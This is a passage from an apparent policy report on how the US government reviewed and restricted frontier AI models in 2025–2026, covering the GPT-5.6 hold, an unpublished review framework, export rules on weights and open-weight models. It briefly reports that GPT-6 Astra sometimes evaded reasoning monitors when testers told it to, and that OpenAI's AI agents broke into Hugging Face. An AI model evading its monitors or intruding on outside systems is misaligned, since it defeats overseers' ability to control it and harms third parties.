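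### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first model to go through something like this review, which officials were still designing. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office had asked OpenAI to release the model only to government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

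Commerce Secretary Lutnick also discussed the release with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware described the call as a warning not to release the model without that approval.

On June 26 OpenAI opened a limited preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, from most to least powerful, Sol, Terra and Luna. About 20 companies got access, all with government approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. Its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said more mildly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman was blunter on X, where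 he accepted extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as teiss reported.

The stated reason for the limit, according to Axios' source, was that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's test results partly support that. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Sol was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos while producing about a third as much output. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without assembling a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the "critical" threshold in the company's internal risk policy. It had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

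Those results are a reasonable basis for a cautious release of Sol. They are a weaker basis for delaying Terra as well, since OpenAI described Terra as performing at about the level of its previous model, GPT-5.5. However, OpenAI found that the smaller versions became better at cyber tasks when they had more time to reason, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company put all three models in its "high" risk category. Officials may have relied on similar evidence, but they published no reasons.

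There is even less evidence for lifting the limit. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that CAISI, the testing centre inside Commerce, did further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined Lutnick in the review, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026). The model went on general release on July 9. Altman told CNBC that day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not name any, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found a danger that OpenAI then fixed, or found little of concern.

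The restriction was fully reversed in only 13 days. Access went from about 20 companies to the general public, and no customer had to rebuild anything. No legal act had imposed the restriction, so there was nothing to reverse legally, and Lutnick could end it without writing a letter.

### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline and went through it with industry staff at the White House on August 4. They did not publish it or let attendees photograph or scan it, so the companies that are supposed to follow it are partly relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The public's information comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

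According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. The framework does not define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

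During a review of up to 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Officials from various agencies conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that officials asked for models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more realistic because the safeguards are in place, but a delay at that stage harms the developer most.

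Open-weight models are outside the framework, and the text reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. No government can recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent. That makes the statement sensible, but it is also a reason to review open-weight models before release, when a government can still keep them from spreading. Under the framework, officials instead review hosted models, which a developer can switch off within hours if the review missed something.

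The administration may have had practical reasons for exempting open-weight models. A voluntary American review was unlikely to attract the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest ones, and reviewing only American open-weight models might only have put them at a disadvantage. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had also told industry they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. Some open-weight developers are not pleased with the exemption, and told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have a government seal of approval.

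On October 13, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen the framework, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### GPT-6 and its successors

OpenAI rated its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, more dangerous than GPT-5.6. It was the first to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,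 called the government a very good partner but declined to explain how the review worked.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of business customers, and promised general access within days. It kept the most advanced cyber abilities for selected partners. It had delayed the launch to add safeguards after a July incident in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

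OpenAI has published much fuller evidence about Astra than the government has. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI monitors for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A reviewer could reasonably have cleared the model or held it on this evidence, so it would be useful to know the government's reasons.

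The level of danger alone does not explain how officials treated the two launches. They approved customers one by one for GPT-5.6, which was below the critical threshold, while Astra, which was above it, was due to reach ordinary subscribers within days. Better safeguards or timing may explain the difference, since the government was improvising in June but had a procedure by September.

OpenAI pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September after widespread security worries (Hale 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). It released GPT-6.2 in mid-November. Because neither the framework nor any reviews have been published, outsiders have little way of knowing what part officials played in either decision.

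### Voluntary review or licensing in fact

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. The administration sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets early access and when the public gets it. In his view, these steps together amount to a licence, even if no single one does. Companies comply because they saw Commerce take two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI accepted its limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against AI regulation, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", according to Nolan.

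When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official cited the clause in the June order that rules out licensing.

The White House is right on the law, because no statute or rule requires a developer to submit a model. OpenAI had also been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic shutdown, which is some evidence that it did not act only out of fear. Just Security's essay suggests another motive: a private arrangement with the government benefits the largest developers by giving them official authority and keeping smaller rivals out. Still, if Lutnick did warn Altman not to release the model without approval, OpenAI did not fully control the timing. OpenAI did not refuse the government's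 request, and the White House's account will not be convincing until a developer refuses one and suffers no consequences.

Calling the arrangement voluntary also makes a restriction harder to contest. When Commerce acted against Anthropic, a customer could at least ask a court to vacate the order. A company that has agreed to a request has no order to challenge, and Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a written explanation of each decision, with secret details removed, and an appeal to a different government authority. Real licensing systems commonly provide both, but a developer under the present arrangement bears much of the burden of a licence without those protections.

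Conner objects to one president having sole, secret power over dangerous models. He does not object to the government having some power over them, and he allows that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. As a hypothetical example of the risk, nothing in the June order would prevent officials from choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out.

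### Holding a model back compared with recalling it

When a government recalls a model, existing users lose a tool they have built into their work. When it delays a release, the developer loses sales and would-be customers keep using what they already have. The hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and the recall of Fable 5 lasted 19, but only the recall interrupted work already under way. A hold does less damage than a recall of the same length. It also prevents some harm that a recall would come too late to stop, such as an attack in the first week after release.

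Officials know less about a model when they hold it before release than when they recall it later. Before release, they have the developer's tests and perhaps their own, but nobody has yet used the model in ordinary conditions. OpenAI conceded in June that no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. After a release, officials can also draw on outsiders' jailbreaks, records of misuse and comparisons with rival products. The government learned of Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, only after the launch. A recall can therefore rest on better evidence, although the government has not shown that it had such evidence in June.

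Holds on releases can easily become routine because few people notice their effects. The recall of Fable 5 brought protests and a lawsuit within two weeks, but most people who would have used GPT-5.6 in late June did not know what they were missing. Officials can also expect blame for clearing a dangerous model, but probably not for taking an extra two weeks. In June OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but by September Altman treated government review as a normal step. He was accepting something milder by then, since he had objected mainly to officials choosing the customers.

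Even a short hold takes up a good part of a model's useful life. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's best public model for 56 days, from July 9 until Astra appeared on September 3. If it had gone public on June 26, it would have had 69 days. The 13-day hold took up nearly a fifth of that time, and a full 30-day review would have taken up more than two-fifths. These fractions assume that the review starts when the model is ready to launch. The delay could be much shorter if government testers worked alongside the developer's own.

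De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. Officials who wanted more time would have to invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. The risk is that a dangerous model is released because the testers were understaffed. But the government could still intervene, and it would have to explain why, which it has not done so far.

### Powers to restrict and recall

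Several American bills would put some of this into law. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have a civilian-led federal body oversee frontier models. Nolan quotes her as saying that this work should happen where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". Conner describes her bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at the kind of law he wants, which would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any use of that power would have to be disclosed publicly and could be challenged in court, and Congress might be able to override it. He would apply the same conditions to restrictions under older laws, including export controls, and to restrictions on open-weight models.

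De Mooy discusses two more bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders after receiving a report of a serious incident. A computing threshold is useful because developers know before training whether a model will cross it. But it goes out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and further training can add dangerous abilities at little cost. De Mooy would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

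The European Union already has a legal power to recall AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model and to demand access for that purpose. Article 93 allows it to ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

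The Act requires more evidence for asking a developer to reduce a risk than for withdrawing or recalling a model. Before the Commission can ask for steps to reduce a risk, its evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Withdrawal and recall only have to be "necessary and appropriate", though in practice the Commission would probably want an evaluation first, if only to defend its decision later. Article 93 also sets no time limit, but it lets the Commission settle a case by opening a dialogue with the developer and making any promised safeguards binding. Lutnick ended the Anthropic restriction in a similar way, but he did so through private letters, and no law set out the steps.

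| | Review under Executive Order 14409 | Commission powers under the AI Act | De Mooy's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer submits a model and the NSA director finds it above a secret cyber threshold | Commission finds a measure "necessary and appropriate" | Published categories of dangerous capability |
| Evidence | Classified benchmark | Evaluation required for risk-reduction measures, with no separate standard for recall | Written reasons tied to published standards |
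| Time limit | Up to 30 days before partners get access, then none | None | Fixed maximum, then release by default |
| Appeal or lifting | None | Right to a hearing, binding commitments, review by EU courts | Appeal to another government authority |

All of these powers concern models that a developer has released or is about to release. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that earlier stage by proposing a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

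David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit. The criticism has some basis, since a large company can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But the wait would most affect the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

A block on training is also easy to undo in practice. The developer can resume the run when officials allow it, and in the meantime no customer has lost a service and no copy of the model has left the developer's control. The developer does lose time, which may be serious if a competitor abroad keeps going. Unlike a wait of 60 to 90 days, a block doesn't end by itself, so Congress would have to decide who can lift it and what the developer must show first.

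## The 2025 export rule on model weights and its withdrawal

The United States published a rule on exporting frontier models before any of these proposals, but officials never enforced it. The Commerce Department announced the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which contains the rule, is mostly about AI chips. It also created a control on model weights, which would have been the first of its kind, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

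### What the entry controlled

The Bureau added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. It covers the "parameters", meaning the weights, of any AI model whose training took 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication). The count includes later stages such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, but not collecting and sorting the data.

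The entry explains how to count. In a simple network with N weights, each item of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the network and 4N on the way back, when the software works out how to adjust the weights. Training on D items therefore takes

operations = 6 × N × D

By this formula, training a model with one trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from.

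Developers could not keep a model's operation count low by training it on material written by a larger model. If more than a tenth of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. The Bureau would presume denial unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based in those places were exempt from the licence requirement and could keep the weights in most other countries, if the data centre was secure enough.

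The security conditions included vetted staff and either round-the-clock guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to leak the weights within six months had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For weights that fill one terabyte, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

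### Models inside and outside the control

The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted access, so a customer in Brazil or India could use a controlled model through an app or an API, even though a company there would probably have been refused a copy of the weights. The Bureau also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the allied places from the deemed-export requirement, so an American laboratory did not need licences for most of its foreign engineers.

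The control did not cover published weights, whatever their size. The Bureau also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the capability of the best open-weight model. Officials would estimate that number by assuming the most efficient published training methods.

| Model or use | Licence required under the 2025 rule? |
|---|---|
| Closed weights, 10²⁶ operations or more and above the open-model line | Yes, with exceptions for companies based in allied places |
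| Closed weights, under 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Closed weights, over 10²⁶ operations but below the open-model line | No |
| Published weights of any size | No |
| Private model built on published weights | Only if the total reached the threshold and the added training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the open-model line, whichever was higher |
| Closed weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export law | Yes, on the same terms |
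| Use of any model through an app or API | No |

The open-model line was a sensible way to handle foreign availability. Nobody has much reason to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download, and the line would have released such closed models from control without anyone having to petition Commerce. None of the government's 2026 restrictions on models included a similar automatic release.

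But the threshold counted training operations, which are an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations by published methods. A developer with better, secret methods might build a far more capable model with 2 × 10²⁶ and could export its weights freely. To give exporters certainty, the Bureau of Industry and Security also specified that the threshold, which could rise, should not fall as methods improved.

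The gap between open and closed models suggests how long such a control could be useful. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap in general ability is similar, the case for guarding any one set of weights would weaken considerably within a year, even if the rule still required a licence to export them.

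### The evidence behind the threshold

The Bureau based its view of the danger on a February 2024 assessment by the Director of National Intelligence and an April 2024 report from the Department of Homeland Security. Both warned that AI could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence assessment also covered cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These were official judgments about where the technology was going, and the Bureau did not tie the threshold to a test that a particular model had failed.

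The rule used training computation as a proxy for ability because research had found that models improve with more weights, data and computation. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations partly because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve little. Government experts also agreed that models at that level would make dangerous work significantly easier. Outsiders could check the claim about foreign suppliers in January 2025, but the experts' claim was a prediction about the next models.

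The Bureau's best argument was that a leak of model weights could be irreversible. A terrorist group that obtained the weights could have the model's full abilities permanently, and after one leak it would be hard to stop further copying. The Bureau wanted to slow the spread of each generation's weights until people understood the risks better and had developed safeguards, which is close to the economists' argument for waiting.

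The same argument applies even more strongly to published weights, which the rule exempted. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks. It promised to keep monitoring them, but a later restriction could have covered only models that nobody had yet published.

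### Two withdrawals in four months

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the export rule was withdrawn. The revocation immediately ended the order's requirement that developers tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the export rule. The export rule took its definition of model weights from the order, but it survived the revocation because its legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, also survived. It was renamed CAISI and tested the safeguards on Fable 5 in 2026.

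Some lawyers expected the export rule to last. On January 30, 2025, Gibson Dunn told clients in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that the rule came out of a broad interagency process and that the concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump's officials. The firm advised companies to start preparing. The administration later withdrew the rule, but the June 2026 order suggests that the same concerns still motivated its officials.

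On May 13 Kessler, the Bureau's head, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Just Security quotes Commerce as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Steptoe also cites the complaint that the rule had undermined relations with other countries. Many friendly governments were outside the list of 18, so their companies faced a presumption of denial for weights and limits on large chip purchases.

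The complaint about burdens is more persuasive for chips than for weights. The chip provisions affected data-centre sales worldwide, whereas the weights control applied to a handful of developers and did not restrict their ordinary customers. The Bureau had estimated that the whole rule would add about 800 filings, although that figure excludes the cost of securing data centres. Neither complaint addressed the Bureau's main claim that a single theft of frontier weights could do permanent harm.

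### An uncertain repeal

Kessler's instruction stopped enforcement but did not change the regulations. Commerce said it would publish a notice in the Federal Register to formalize the withdrawal and would issue a replacement rule later. It did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) pointed out.

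It is unclear whether the Bureau ever formally removed the text. In July 2026, the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still linked to an entry in the government's regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but agenda entries show only what an agency plans to do. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in the policy database AGORA, labels the rule "now defunct", which is accurate about its practical effect, but gives no date of repeal.

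How easily a later administration could bring the control back depends on whether entry 4E091 is still in the regulations. If it is, officials could revive it by announcing that they will enforce it, though they would need to give fair warning to companies that had relied on Kessler's instruction. If the Bureau has removed the entry, officials would need a new rule, but they could issue one quickly because the 2018 Act exempts export rules from the usual requirements of advance notice and public comment. The Bureau used that exemption in January 2025 and took comments, 67 in all, only after it had issued the rule.

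### The threshold after two years

A revived control would also need a new threshold. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on X that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the models under that figure advanced the frontier. The figures cover later training as well as the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that Mythos and Fable could have been exceptions that used more, so the entry might still have covered the year's most dangerous models.

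The rule might have covered others too, because of its provision on data generated by other models. Suppose a new Claude model used 6 × 10²⁵ operations and learned substantially from the output of an older, unpublished model that had used the same number. Each is below the threshold, but the rule would count the new model as having used at least 1.2 × 10²⁶. McCandlish's disclosure doesn't show how many Claude models would have crossed the threshold in this way.

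Even so, the number of operations used to train a model was a poor guide to its ability by 2026. If developers need only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a rate chosen only for illustration, then after two years they can match a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵. They could then export, without a licence, weights as capable as those the Bureau had wanted to guard.

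The Bureau of Industry and Security had reason to expect this. It said the link between computation and performance held for "a fixed model architecture", and that closed developers were already using secret methods to get more ability out of the same computation. It also promised to consider better measures as they appeared. McCandlish's figures are therefore strong evidence against leaving the threshold unchanged for years, but weaker evidence against a control on weights that officials keep up to date.

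The alternatives also have problems. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Tests of dangerous abilities, like the NSA's classified benchmark, measure what officials care about, but a developer cannot know the score until there is a model to test.

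### What the withdrawal cost

The withdrawal in May 2025 mainly removed the security standard for weights stored abroad. A later rule could impose the same standard on foreign data centres, but it could not recover weights stolen in the meantime. Companies also lost a public definition of what the government considered dangerous enough to control, and a procedure for asking the Bureau whether a particular model met it. The withdrawal did not affect customers' access, which the rule had never restricted.

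The control that Secretary Lutnick's letter imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 was new and much broader than the 2025 rule, which did not restrict hosted access and largely exempted developers' own foreign staff. Commerce could not have achieved the same result by keeping or reinstating the rule.

A letter is the better tool when officials have only hours to act. Lutnick could write a letter about two named models without a general definition or a decision on how to treat other developers' models. The Bureau had spent about a year consulting other departments and the intelligence agencies before it issued the 2025 rule. Reinstating the rule would let it reuse much of that work, though not the outdated threshold, and would bind every developer to the same published terms. Just Security warned in June 2026 that without broader safety rules Commerce might have to keep sending private directives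 to single companies. Under the 2025 rule, a developer could have worked out for itself when its model could be exported freely, whereas Anthropic had to wait for Lutnick's next letter.

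## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

The Commerce Department could shut off Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled every copy. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can shut off every copy, including the developer. Governments worried about open-weight models have mostly restricted the things around them, such as apps, use on official devices and public contracts.

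### Where the copies go

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a site such as Hugging Face, with a licence setting out what users may do. People download the files, and some post copies elsewhere. Others compress the model to run on cheaper machines or fine-tune it for a particular job. Cloud companies run it for customers who lack the hardware, and software companies build it into products. A company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on without disclosing where it came from, as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) point out in a joint report on Chinese models. Some businesses that end up using the model may not know who developed it.

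In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

A government can still act at several points, though each leaves some users out of reach.

| Point of control | What a government can do | What it cannot reach |
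|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Require a review or forbid the release | Developers in other countries |
| Download sites | Order sites in its jurisdiction to remove the files | Foreign sites, file-sharing networks, existing copies |
| Cloud hosting | Set conditions for companies that run the model for others | Users' own machines and foreign clouds |
| App stores | Have the developer's app removed | The developer's website, and other apps built on the same weights |
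| Official devices and procurement | Bar officials and contractors from using the model | Everyone else |
| Private copies | Punish particular uses, such as hacking | The copy itself |

Although anyone can download the largest open models, most users rent access to them from a cloud company that a government can regulate, because the models need so much hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in working memory. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can require millions of dollars in hardware (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

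That influence fades as small models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Publication also ends the developer's control over safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards by further training, which costs very little compared with building the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the flawed one. By contrast, when Anthropic trained its new classifier for Fable 5, every user got it at once, whether they wanted it or not.

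### The 2024 decision to monitor

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had asked for advice on the subject, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave it in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency advised the government to watch for new dangers but to "refrain from restricting the availability of open model weights for currently available systems", according to its accompanying fact sheet.

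NTIA based its advice on marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or without AI. A model's ability to explain a chemical process adds little marginal risk if a library textbook already describes the process, even if the chemical is dangerous. The ability to plan an attack would add a lot if nothing else available could do it. By this test, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions, as the advocacy group Public Knowledge noted at the time.

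The NTIA treated the decision as open to revision. It wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act if warranted, possibly by restricting model weights. Officials would gather the evidence by encouraging standards and transparency, supporting research, and keeping portfolios of particular risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

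Some of the monitoring happened even though President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025. American and British government testers assessed Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, and Webster reports that they rated recent top Chinese models significantly behind the frontier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, later identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Anyone could already download these models when they were tested. The results could still inform a decision about the next model, but in August 2026 the administration left open models out of its review framework.

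The marginal-risk test, which compares each release with what is already available, can also miss risk that builds up over many permanent releases. Suppose each of ten open releases makes some attack 20 percent easier than the last one did. Every release passes the test, yet by the tenth the attack is about 6.2 times easier (1.2¹⁰) than at the start, and no government can recall the models. NTIA could reply that closed models and other tools would have improved in the meantime, so open weights account for only part of the increase. It had also limited its advice to the models of 2024 and asked officials to keep reassessing. To detect the cumulative increase, those reassessments need to measure risk against a fixed baseline.

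### The 2025 limits on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the weights of its R1 model on January 20, 2025. It also offered R1 free through an app and a website that ran on its own servers. Within weeks, several governments restricted the app or the website, mostly because of how DeepSeek handled users' data.

On January 30, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' personal data. DeepSeek had answered the authority's questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which left the two sides little to negotiate about. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order.

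South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had new downloads of the DeepSeek app suspended from February 15, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. Downloads resumed on April 28, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

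Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early February, and several South Korean ministries blocked it on their own computers. Governments can easily impose or lift such bans because they are instructing their own employees, but the bans don't affect anyone else.

None of these measures applied to the weights. By the end of January Microsoft and Amazon were both offering R1 on their own clouds, so a company in Milan or Seoul could use the model without sending anything to DeepSeek. This solved the privacy problem that had worried the regulators, so it was not really evasion. South Korea's suspension met every test of a reversible restriction. It had a clear reason and a condition for lifting it, and the service came back after ten weeks. The suspension worked because the commission was regulating a hosted service.

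Suspending an app in 2025 could not keep a model's capabilities from attackers, and the commission had never meant it to. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for probing networks that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model.

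### Chinese models inside American companies

Two House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, and their Republican chairmen published the results on November 20, 2026. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

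Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and one of them is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The chairmen accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. They also concede that much of the use is hard to track, and they call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the examples do not show how common the practice is.

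The chairmen compare the models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. Smalley reports a warning that removing Chinese models would also take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

The figure of several years comes from the telecoms case. For AI, the chairmen write that replacing models built on a Chinese original can take "months of work", and that finding them all is harder than finding a radio on a tower. Airbnb knows which models it runs and could switch its assistant to another after retraining and testing it. A hospital whose scheduling software contains a renamed Qwen model would first have to find it. A ban could therefore take effect quickly at large companies but take years to reach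 everyone else.

The comparison with Huawei is also weaker because a carrier depends on its supplier for parts and updates, whereas a downloaded model on American machines needs nothing more from Alibaba, and Beijing cannot switch it off. The chairmen have a better argument when they warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. A company that runs the model on its own computers is still exposed to that risk.

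They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The administration had already considered stronger measures, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In 2025 it considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered using the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Zhipu was already on that list, but anyone could still download its models.

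A liability rule would probably reach the most users, because it would apply to the cloud companies that run large models. It would also be simple to repeal. But it would burden careful American hosts the most, and some of their customers might then download the weights and run them with less security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models", so a broad restriction would leave American companies with worse open models until domestic ones caught up. A milder bill, which advanced in Congress in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

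### Beijing's hold on its own developers

China's government is best placed to restrict these models because it can act before publication. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. By early July 2026, officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

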